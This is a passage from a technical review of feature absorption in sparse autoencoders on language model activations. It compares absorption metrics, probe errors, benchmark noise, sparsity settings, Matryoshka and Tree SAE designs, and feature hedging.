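kubadvorak concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption on this property. Capitalisation is common and correlated with many other things, so an autoencoder with 16,000 latents may spread it over several of them (feature hedging), and one of these can dominate the projection partly by geometric accident. On this reading, ablation correctly finds no single latent that the model uses in place of the main ones.

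The way word latents work also makes this plausible. Chanin and colleagues describe a typical one as firing on "Snake", "SNAKE" and "snakes" alike. All of these start with S, so the latent can take over "starts with S" without ever being wrong. But they are not all capitalised, so if it took over capitalisation it would add the wrong direction on "snakes". Every capitalised token implies capitalisation just as every S-word implies S, but the latent that would have to do the absorbing doesn't. If most word latents ignore case, we should expect little absorption of capitalisation even from a perfect metric. (The post doesn't make this argument, and it would fail for words that nearly always appear with a capital, such as "London".)

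Ablation may also miss real absorption, because the original metric requires that a latent affect the answer to one particular prompt. A model can represent capitalisation at a word and use it later to continue the text, without relying on the same direction when asked whether the word is capitalised. A latent could then carry the concept's direction in place of the main latent but have no measurable effect on that answer. Karvonen and colleagues removed ablation for a similar reason.

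Which reading is better depends partly on why one is measuring absorption. Someone tracing how the model computes an answer needs to know which latents affect it, so a direction that has no effect on the answer is irrelevant. If the latent is instead used as a detector, it needs to fire whenever the concept is present, whether or not the model uses that information. But this use also requires the probe direction to represent the concept.

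Over-reporting seems the more likely explanation for most of the 16 tokens, because the rate is so close to chance. Repeating the two ablations from the "short" example, with and without the probe direction, could settle this for each token. If neither ablation changed the answer on any of several prompts that depend on capitalisation, the overlap would probably be accidental.

kubadvorak acknowledges that the test covers one model family, one collection of autoencoders and one property with enough data. He or she claims only that the metrics disagree on this property, and doesn't show a case where trusting the projection metric led to a practical mistake. When the post appeared, work was under way to extend the test to other autoencoder designs and another property.

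### Errors in the probe direction

If the probe direction differs slightly from the feature's true direction, unrelated latents can look like absorbing ones. Let $f$ be the true direction and write the probe as

$$p = \cos\theta\, f + \sin\theta\, e,$$

where $e$ is a unit vector at right angles to $f$ that represents the error. A latent with decoder direction $d$ then has a cosine with the probe of

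$$d \cdot p = \cos\theta\,(d \cdot f) + \sin\theta\,(d \cdot e).$$

Suppose the probe is fairly good, with a cosine of 0.9 to the true direction. Then $\sin\theta$ is about 0.44. A latent that contains none of the true feature but has a cosine of 0.3 with the error will have a cosine of 0.13 with the probe, slightly more than latent 1085 has. (These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true directions.)

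The error is probably systematic. Names are usually capitalised, so a probe for capitalisation can improve its accuracy by including some of the direction for names. Latents for particular names would then seem to encode capitalisation even if they encode only that the word is a name. A random-direction baseline doesn't detect this error, because a random direction has no such correlation with names.

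A probe can classify perfectly and still point in a different direction from the feature. If two features have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with a cosine of $c$, a probe that reads the strength of $f_1$ without interference from $f_2$ must be at right angles to $f_2$. Within the plane of the two features, it must point along $f_1 - c f_2$. This is the best direction for detecting the feature, but the decoder has to reproduce $f_1$, because that is what the model adds when the feature is present. Latent 6510 and its probe have a cosine of 0.52, so a good latent and a probe can be about 59° apart. We can't tell from the cosine which of them is closer to the feature.

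High accuracy on test tokens doesn't rule out these errors, because many directions can classify the same tokens correctly. The problem is probably worst for rare letters. In the layer-19 results file, the probe classified 90 test tokens correctly as starting with X. With an 80/20 split, the training set would contain roughly 360 such tokens, fewer than the 2,304 components of the direction being fitted.

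The score also depends on where zero lies along the probe direction. A logistic probe has an intercept, a constant that it adds before deciding, but SAEBench's formula as published uses only the projection $a \cdot p$. If the average activation has a large component along $p$, that component enters $P_{model}$ for every token, whether or not the letter is present. In the previous section's example, the activation's projection was 10, the main latents supplied 4 and the score was 0.5. If the average activation shifted the projection by −7 and the autoencoder's bias reproduced the shift, $P_{model}$ would be 3. The main latents' contribution of 4 would then exceed the whole projection, and the score would be 0 even though every latent behaved as before.

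These errors affect the projection metric more, because every term in its score depends on the probe direction. The original metric uses that direction only to classify tokens and apply the cosine threshold, then relies on the model's answer. Using the same probes to compare autoencoders for the same layer may cancel some of the error, but not all of it if one autoencoder has more latents in the direction of the error than another. Training several probes on different parts of the vocabulary and recomputing the score with each would show how much the result depends on the probe.

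### Noise, validity and missing controls

The main audit of SAEBench includes no such repetition. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the suite's metrics but left out absorption, reasoning that it diagnoses a specific fault and doesn't measure general quality. That is a good reason to skip the audit's criterion that scores should improve during training, because training produces absorption. It's a weaker reason to skip the other criteria, since a diagnostic test should still give similar results with a different random seed and agree with the truth where the truth is known.

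The metrics that the audit did cover varied widely in how noisy they were. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If two autoencoders are each tested once on the accuracy of their best single latent as a classifier, their scores would need to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The standard deviation reached 39% of the average score at one setting of a test that checks whether removing latents for one profession leaves the others intact.

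These results don't tell us the corresponding figure for absorption, but there are reasons to expect some noise. The vocabulary is split randomly into training and test tokens, and both the probes and the choice of main latents depend on that split. A small change in F1 can then have a large effect on the score. For example, the latent for upper-case L becomes a main latent if adding it raises F1 by 0.031, but not if it raises F1 by 0.029, in which case every capitalised L-word may count as a miss. Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests to be deterministic, which makes the results reproducible but hides how much they would change with another seed.

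The audit also used synthetic activations with known features. On these, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues had singled out this metric and the absorption score as showing especially clear differences between designs. Spurious correlation removal showed those differences without being valid, so they can't establish that the absorption score is valid either.

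Chanin's controls could be applied to absorption with little change. One shuffles the decoder columns of a trained autoencoder, so that each latent fires as before but adds another latent's direction. Classification accuracy with the best five latents was unaffected (0.858 before, 0.857 after), because that test uses only the encoder. The score for causal editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The absorption test also picks its main latents by how they fire, so it would pick the same ones after shuffling. Those latents would now add nearly unrelated directions, and by the published formula the absorption fraction should rise towards 1, counting the damage as absorption.

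A basic check of this kind, with five runs and newly trained probes, would take about five hours on one consumer graphics card. Karvonen and colleagues report that the absorption test on such a card takes an average of 33 minutes for setup and 26 minutes for each autoencoder.

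## Co-occurrence, sparsity level and the appearance of hierarchy

Absorption of one latent by another does not establish that the language model arranges the two concepts in a hierarchy, because the concepts could be related more loosely. They may often occur together, like umbrellas and rain. One may imply the other without being a kind of it, as "Monday" implies a capital letter in edited English. Or one may be a kind of the other, as a pig is a kind of mammal. A kind-of relation brings implication with it, and implication brings co-occurrence, but the reverse does not hold in either case. The autoencoder's loss does not distinguish between these relations, and in the toy models absorption occurred even without strict implication.

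### Counting absorption from labels and firings

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures absorption by counting overlaps between sets of tokens. It treats a concept as the set of tokens that carry its label, and a latent as the set of tokens on which it fires. (Zhang, Lin and colleagues are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *HiPACE*.)

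They applied this to the first-letter task with 36 autoencoders from SAEBench. Half were ReLU and half TopK, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six sparsity levels at each width. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, each placed after two example lines, and the activations came from layer 12. They chose latents on 80% of the tokens and computed results on the rest.

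Letters are the parent concepts and two-letter prefixes such as "st" are the child concepts. In the autoencoder, each letter has one or more parent latents, which correspond to the main latents of the earlier metrics. Any other latent counts as a child latent if at least half of the tokens it fires on begin with the letter. A token counts as absorbed if a child latent fires on it and no parent latent does. If neither kind fires, the token counts only as a miss.

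This rule needs no ablation, projection or cosine threshold. Across the TopK autoencoders, its results correlated at 0.975 with a probe-based rate that used the same thresholds as SAEBench's December 2024 beta. That comparison still used the probe to choose the parent latents. When the group instead chose the latents with the largest difference in mean activation between the letter's tokens and other tokens, the correlation was 0.993. Ranking these autoencoders therefore requires the labels but not the probe.

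Despite the correlations, the two measures can find different amounts of absorption. In a ReLU autoencoder with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 187, the set-based rate was 3% and the probe-based rate was 12%. The set-based rule also does not test whether the child latent supplies any of the letter's direction. A latent for "stasis" could fire only because the word is "stasis", while the autoencoder fails to reconstruct the letter.

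A plain count of misses is a much worse substitute and correlates at only 0.15 with the probe-based rate. Counting only the misses where another latent associated with the letter fires raises the correlation to 0.95. The difference comes from sparse ReLU autoencoders. At an L0 below about 50, their parent latents fire on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent associated with the letter fires on the rest. SAEBench's published settings would count nearly all of these misses as full absorption.

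### The same letters at three sparsity levels

Results for the widest TopK autoencoders, averaged over letters, depend heavily on L0:

| Measure | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parent latent fires when a child latent fires | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Letter's tokens on which only a child latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Precision of the parent latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
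| F1 of the parent latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters with at least half their tokens covered by one parent latent | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

All three autoencoders were trained on the same layer of the same language model, so the model's own organisation of letters can't explain the differences. At an L0 of 40, a letter and its children look like absorption. At 160 they look like a hierarchy, and at 640 the parent latent fires on so many letters that it no longer represents any of them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that these are stages of one relation, and that anyone making a claim about an autoencoder's structure should also report its sparsity.

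The probability of 0.91 at an L0 of 160 overstates how tidy the hierarchy is. Parent latents have an average precision of 0.42, so they fire mostly on tokens that begin with some other letter. A latent that fires more widely will coincide with more child latents regardless of meaning, so part of the rise from 0.41 to 0.91 comes from breadth rather than filled gaps. Some of it is a real improvement, since F1 also rises from 0.39 to 0.55. At an L0 of 640, F1 falls to 0.19, and the probability of 0.99 mostly reflects breadth. A useful control would measure how often the parent latent fires along with latents of the same size that are unrelated to the letter.

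Width also matters. At an L0 of 40, a child latent fired alone on only 2% of tokens in the autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, compared with 35% in the one with 65,000. Yet in the smaller autoencoder, the parent latent fired only 65% of the time when a child latent did. This conditional probability can be low even with little absorption if child latents rarely fire.

In the TopK autoencoders, the encoder still seems to detect the letter when the parent latent doesn't fire, but other latents outrank the parent. On tokens where a child latent fired and the parent didn't, the parent's value before the $k$ largest were selected was positive 85% to 96% of the time at $k = 20$, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. At $k = 80$ and above, the parent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so raising $k$ slightly would not usually make it fire.

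### Absorbing latents that are not children

In the "short" example, the absorbing latent fires on forms of one word, all of which begin with S. Many absorbing latents don't fit this pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 autoencoders, counting any latent that carries a letter's direction in place of the parent latents on at least three test tokens. For 99.99% of them, neither the absorbing latent nor the parent latent fired on at least 70% of the tokens where the other fired. They infer that absorption is an overlap between two concepts rather than a relation between child and parent.

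That statistic is weaker evidence than it looks, because absorbing latents are selected for firing where the parent latent doesn't. In the toy model with complete absorption, the two latents never fire together, so they would fail this test too, even though one feature strictly implies the other. In the six TopK autoencoders with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fire don't begin with the letter. This is better evidence because it relies on labels and doesn't depend on where the parent latent fails to fire.

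In a TopK autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, the parent latent for S fails to fire on 682 test tokens that begin with S. Latent 2108 alone absorbs 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR". But it fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it also responds to "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with S, odds of about 5 to 4, compared with 19 to 1 in the toy model with imperfect nesting. Even so, its cosine with the probe direction is 0.476, about four times that of the latent for "short".

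The parent latent doesn't quite represent "starts with S" either. For each letter, the group looked for the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. At least 70% of the tokens that latent fires on began with the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of letter and autoencoder. The latent for B, for instance, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". These latents typically respond to a letter near the start of a token, most often in first or second place. On this reading, "S near the start" and "st anywhere" are two overlapping concepts, and the autoencoder uses the more specific one where both apply. The absorption rate counts this as a fault because the human label is "starts with S".

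A strict human hierarchy can therefore disappear in the autoencoder. Every token that begins with "tw" begins with T, but in one autoencoder the smallest latent that covers "tw" is the latent for W, and only 6% of that latent's tokens activate the latent for T. Across 58,104 comparisons between nested concepts, the corresponding latents were nested in 0.8%. In 39% the same latent covered both concepts, in 29% neither latent contained the other, and in 30% the broader concept had no usable latent. Small size doesn't explain why prefixes fall outside their letter's latent, since 27% of prefixes did but only 1.4% of random subsets of the same size did. Word lists gave a similar result, with the latents for weekdays and months often lying outside the latent for time words.

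These results concern isolated vocabulary tokens, and the 70% threshold is a choice. They also describe the autoencoder, not the model. A probe predicted the first letter from the same activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained the information that "tw" words begin with T.

### When the parent fires on every child input

If absorption is poor evidence of a hierarchy, its opposite might be better: a parent latent that fires whenever the child latent does. *Tree SAE* calls this activation coverage. For a parent latent $p$ and a child latent $c$,

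$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of inputs on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{number of inputs on which } c \text{ fires}}.$$

Coverage is the same kind of quantity as the conditional probability that rose from 0.41 to 0.91 above. Earlier work used coverage or similar measures to identify hierarchical pairs. *Tree SAE* argues that high coverage is necessary but not sufficient for hierarchy, and supports this with latents from autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small.

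Latent 1343 in one autoencoder fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". It has high coverage of three other latents. Two respond to more specific expressions of time, as one would hope. The third, latent 15275, responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Latent 1343 fires only weakly on those words, but the formula counts any activation above zero. In another autoencoder, latent 3098 fires on 20% of test tokens and has no interpretable meaning, yet it has perfect coverage of most of the narrow latents.

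#### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a condition on directions. To test a pair, one first trains a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens. The probe's direction, $d_c^*$, is the proxy for the child concept. One then measures how well each latent's decoder direction matches it and keeps the smaller of the two values:

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right).$$

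The score is the smaller of the two latents' decoder cosines with the probe, so it is high only when both latents help to reconstruct the child concept. In an invented example where the child's cosine is 0.6, a related parent at 0.3 would give a score of 0.3, and an unrelated one at 0.02 would give 0.02. In its larger comparison, the paper uses ranks instead of a fixed cut-off, and requires both decoder directions to be among the five in the autoencoder that best match the probe.

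It would be cheaper to use the child's encoder direction instead of a new probe, but this doesn't work. Let $k$ be the cosine between the two decoder directions. For small $k$, training pushes the child's encoder towards roughly $d_c - k\,d_p$, which removes its overlap with the parent:

$$(d_c - k\,d_p)\cdot d_p = k - k = 0.$$

The encoder direction would therefore give a score near zero to related and unrelated parents alike.

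The condition on directions can't replace coverage either. The probe for latent 7487, which responds to "Monday", matches the decoder of latent 4002 slightly better than that of the time latent. Latent 4002 fires on tokens like "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as numerical prefixes. "Mon" is spelled like the start of "Monday", but latent 4002 doesn't cover the inputs on which the "Monday" latent fires.

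Together the two conditions reject the political latent and the meaningless dense one, but they can also reject true pairs. Nested features must satisfy coverage, but the latents that represent them need not. Under complete absorption the two latents never fire together, so their coverage is zero even though the features are perfectly nested. A search for hierarchies by coverage will therefore miss the pairs that absorption has affected most. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in image autoencoders in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, where both complete and partial absorption make the resulting hierarchies worse.

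The reconstruction condition has a similar gap when features are at right angles. In the basic toy model, inputs contain both features ($f_1 + f_2$), the parent alone ($f_1$) or neither. The best direction for separating the first kind from the others is $f_2$, which has a cosine of zero with the parent's direction. A faithful parent latent would then get a score of zero. In practice a probe often picks up some of the parent's direction, because most tokens contain neither feature, but how much it picks up depends on the data and the training of the probe. (*Tree SAE* doesn't discuss this case.)

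#### From inclusion to "is a kind of"

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how often inclusion between latents corresponds to a kind-of relation. They collected 269,580 latents from their autoencoders and paired each one with the smallest latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens that activate it. For a sample of pairs, a language model wrote a short rule describing each latent. A pair passed if the broader latent's rule matched the narrower latent's tokens and the narrower latent's rule did not match the broader latent's other tokens.

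| Share of tokens on which the broader latent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

For example, the latents for Reuters and CNN lie under one for news media. No pair passed when a random latent of the same size replaced the broader one. But 87% of the narrower latents lie under a latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens, and only 3% of the sampled pairs of that kind passed. If the sampled rates hold generally, and all the remaining pairs passed at the highest rate, 70%, only about $0.87 \times 0.03 + 0.13 \times 0.70 \approx 12\%$ of inclusions would be kind-of relations. The samples are small, but the gap between 70% and 3% is too large to be due to chance. A narrow parent latent is much better evidence of a real hierarchy than a high coverage score.

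### What a wrong L0 does to correlated features

Absorption falls as L0 rises, but the letter results show that a high L0 causes other problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0 and that autoencoders with a higher or lower L0 learn wrong features. In their toy models, the correct L0 is the average number of true features present in an input.

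Their smallest example has five features at right angles, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is positively correlated with the other four, but no feature implies another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution as the latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

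An autoencoder with too few active latents must leave some features out. It can reduce the resulting error if each latent also adds a little of the features that usually occur with its own. In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features with the same L0. Selecting the autoencoder with the lower error would therefore favor the wrong features.

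This mixing can look like absorption. If the latent for the first feature drops out of the active set on some input, and another latent supplies a small part of that feature's direction, SAEBench would score the input as fully absorbed, even though the two features are only correlated.

#### Finding the right L0 in a language model

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to estimate it from the decoder. Latents that mix in parts of one another's features should have decoder directions that overlap more, so they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents that they trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks also peaked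 near that point. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this measure.

The check is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at picking the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine stays almost flat over a wide range of values. Absorption can also raise the average cosine, since a fully absorbing child latent in the original toy model has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent latent.

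An L0 of 200 also conflicts with the earlier result for first letters, where single latents in Gemma Scope had their best F1 at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. The autoencoders and tasks were different, and in at least one of the newer tests each classifier could combine 16 latents. Several imprecise latents can make a good classifier together even if none is good alone. This is consistent with the letter results above, where the average parent latent had a precision of only 0.42 at an L0 of 160, close to the recommended value. An L0 that suits the whole autoencoder may not give a clean latent for a particular concept.

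Starting training with too low an L0 may also cause errors that remain after L0 reaches the correct value. In the larger toy model, autoencoders that began at an L0 of 2 and rose to the correct value of 11 kept many wrong features, while those that began at 20 and came down to 11 still learned the right ones.

#### Known hierarchies

The hierarchy is known exactly in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. At most one child of a given parent can occur in the same input. Features across the whole set are weakly correlated, and an average input contains 34 of them.

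The recommended autoencoders have only 4,096 latents. Chanin points out that, counting down from the most frequent feature, this is enough for the upper levels of the trees but only part of the lowest. They therefore have room for nearly all the parents but not for many of the most specific children, which resembles the situation in a language model.

As L0 rose from 15 to 45, recall increased and precision fell, as on the first-letter task. The best F1 for any autoencoder design was about 0.88, while supervised probes on the same activations reached 0.974. The labels are exact and every feature is a linear direction, so the gap must come from the autoencoders and how they were trained.

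The share of it that comes from absorption is unclear. The published scores average over all latents, so they combine the effects of nesting, correlation and insufficient width. Strengthening the correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, so nesting is not the only cause. One could isolate absorption by comparing each parent latent's recall on inputs where the parent feature occurs alone with its recall on inputs where one of its children is also present. Any drop when a child is present would be the child's effect. The amount of absorption measured this way would still depend on settings that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how deeply they are nested.

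In a second test with known features, hierarchy made almost no difference to the results. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used 256 features in 64 dimensions and varied the share of nested feature pairs from 0% to 100%. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty under a strict protocol and another 3,300 with a faster optimiser. None recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that merged two of them, as a fully absorbing child latent does. At most 4.6% of features had a closely matching latent without nesting, and at most 4.5% did with complete nesting.

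Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. The autoencoders with 256 latents used between 75 and 123 of them on an average input, counting even tiny activations, although only four to eight true features were present. This is far above the true L0, where *Sparse but Wrong* also found degenerate solutions. A latent can't recognisably absorb its neighbour's feature if neither latent represents a feature, so an autoencoder can lack absorption even when every feature in the data is nested. The experiment is less informative about nesting itself, because making a pair nested also reduced the child's frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024. Separating the effects of nesting and rarity would require nested and independent children that are equally rare.

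## Architectures that lower absorption, and what they trade for it

Researchers mostly use absorption scores to rank autoencoder designs, and several newer designs score far lower than a standard one. A low score can mean that the parent latent fires wherever it should or, as in Plascencia's experiment, that the autoencoder has no latent for the parent. The Matryoshka autoencoder is the best-studied of the low-scoring designs, and the evidence suggests that it falls between these two cases.

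### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and divide them into dictionaries that sit inside one another like Russian dolls. Their main version has dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, each containing all the smaller ones. A training step works as follows:

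1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents once, and BatchTopK keeps the strongest.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation five times. The first reconstruction uses only the first 2,048 latents, the second uses the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set.
3. The loss adds the five squared errors with equal weight.

If $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

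$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

plus a standard term that revives dead latents. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, but one among the last 34,816 contributes only to the fifth. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input with few latents, so general concepts tend to end up there and specific ones, such as single words, come later.

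The toy model with two nested features shows why absorption stops paying. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent and the full dictionary contains both latents. On an input with both features, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$, so the inner reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1$ and its squared error is

$$\lVert (f_1 + f_2) - (1-\delta) f_1 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2.$$

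The 1 comes from the child feature, for which the inner dictionary has no latent. The $\delta^2$ is the cost of absorption. An ordinary autoencoder avoids that cost because the child latent makes up the difference, but here the child latent is out of reach. If each level has its own L1 penalty, as in Bussmann and colleagues' toy experiment, absorption saves $\lambda\delta$ twice. The terms that depend on $\delta$ are then

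$$p_{11}\left(\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta\right),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the child latent takes over 2% of the parent's direction instead of all of it. The frequency $p_{11}$ cancels out, so this holds for common and rare children alike.

The protection works only between latents at different levels. If "starts with S" and "short" were both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction that included one would include the other, and absorption would improve sparsity as much as before.

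### What the design achieves and costs

On artificial data with a tree of features, the parent latents of a standard autoencoder stopped firing when their children were present, while those of a Matryoshka autoencoder kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues found an example outside spelling in a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the general latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had latents for both names and a general latent that fired on female words without exceptions.

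On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on the same data in the same order. The Matryoshka autoencoder needed an average of one latent per first letter, and BatchTopK needed three. Bussmann and colleagues cite the December 2024 release of SAEBench, so these rates are probably shares of fully absorbed tokens rather than the fractional scores of the later version.

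The Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed slightly less accurately than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. At larger L0 values, the language model predicted about equally well with either autoencoder's reconstructions. The Matryoshka autoencoder took about 50% longer to train.

Absorption and reconstruction also moved in opposite directions when they varied the design. Weighting each level by the number of latents it adds improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption, and so did using three levels instead of five. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further, but predictions and automated interpretability scores became clearly worse. (Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it fires.)

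In the SAEBench comparison, Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the eight tests at L0 values between 40 and 200. These included absorption, causal editing and the accuracy of the best single latent as a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the advantage grew with width. But the designers' online post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, described the results on sparse probing and automated interpretability as mixed.

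### Feature hedging

The inner dictionary can reduce the error from the missing child by tilting the parent latent towards the child's direction. The calculation above omitted this effect by treating the 1 in $1+\delta^2$ as fixed.

Take an autoencoder with a single latent that uses the direction $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$ for both encoding and decoding. Its average squared error is

$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}\left(1 - \sin 2\theta\right),$$

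which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. If the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, as in the earlier toy model, the best angle is about 13°. The latent then contains about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, and the error falls from 0.050 to 0.038. A latent that represents the parent exactly is therefore not the best solution.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder on data with these frequencies. The child's share in the latent was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and decoder, matching the formula. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't correct this, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs.

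They also tried looser relations between the two features:

| Relation | How often feature 2 occurs with and without feature 1 | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% and 20% | Feature 1 alone |
| Nested | 20% and 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% and 10% | The same mixture under a weak penalty, feature 1 alone under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% and 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

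Hedging and absorption are easy to confuse because both can involve a parent and a child feature, but they change the parent latent's encoder in opposite ways. Absorption subtracts the child's direction, while hedging adds it, which makes the latent fire more strongly when the child is present. Hedging also distorts the parent's decoder direction, which absorption leaves correct. Reconstruction error causes hedging, which worsens as the autoencoder gets narrower, whereas the sparsity constraint causes absorption, which worsens as the autoencoder gets wider.

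Neither absorption metric detects hedging. A latent with the 13° tilt fires on every input that contains the parent, so the original rate is zero. When the child is also present, the latent contributes about 1.17 times the parent's direction. That is more than the whole projection, so SAEBench also gives the input a score of 0. (This too is a calculation from the toy model, with the probe pointing exactly along $f_1$.)

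#### Measuring it in language models

In language models, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to one copy, and trained both copies on another 250 million. If the old latents had mixed in parts of features that now have their own latents, training should remove those parts from the old latents. The "hedging degree" is how far the old decoder directions shift within the space spanned by the new latents, minus how far they shift within the space spanned by 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption by a new latent should change only the parent's encoder.

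On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far more severe in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it did not reach zero even with 65,536. In a separate example, one latent added to an autoencoder with 8,192 responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets.

The random baseline is probably too lenient, because trained latents favour directions in which activations vary a lot, and any further training would also shift old latents in those directions. This could explain a hedging degree slightly above zero, but it less easily explains the steep rise in narrow autoencoders.

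### Trading one fault for the other

The inner levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder are narrow autoencoders. The smallest in Bussmann and colleagues' main version has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe. The design relies on these narrow autoencoders to learn parent features correctly, but hedging mixes in parts of the child features. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging.

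Since the two faults push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, they can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave each level's loss a weight $\beta$ and tested this on one parent with three equally common children, with only the parent latent in the inner level. That latent took on positive components of all three children when the inner loss alone controlled it, and negative ones when $\beta = 0$, which gives an ordinary autoencoder. At $\beta = 0.25$ the components nearly vanished, and the autoencoder was almost perfect.

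The test conditions were favourable because training started from the correct solution and the children had equal frequencies. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value, 0.17, the parent latent still showed slight hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest.

They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, using five levels and ten random seeds per setting. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was a fixed multiple of the weight of the level just outside it. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka. A multiplier of about 0.75, which leaves the innermost level with a weight of 0.32, beat both on single-latent classification, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation,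 which deletes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work. Absorption remained low. Spurious correlation removal, however, improved at higher multipliers, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders hedge in real language models is still indirect. The published hedging degrees are for ordinary L1 and BatchTopK autoencoders, and reweighting could help for other reasons, such as better reconstruction. But the toy results show that a latent can have a perfect absorption score and a wrong direction, so low absorption doesn't imply correct features.

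The Matryoshka scores still reflect a real gain for anyone who wants a single latent per concept, because the SAE represents a letter with one latent instead of three. Hedging alone would not improve single-latent classification. The better scores on spurious correlation removal are weaker evidence, because that test did poorly in Chanin's audit.

### Gates between parent and child

*Tree SAE* prevents full absorption by construction. It assigns most latents a parent at an earlier level and sets a child latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive. If "starts with S" were the parent of "short", "short" could fire only when "starts with S" also fired. During training, the method periodically moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

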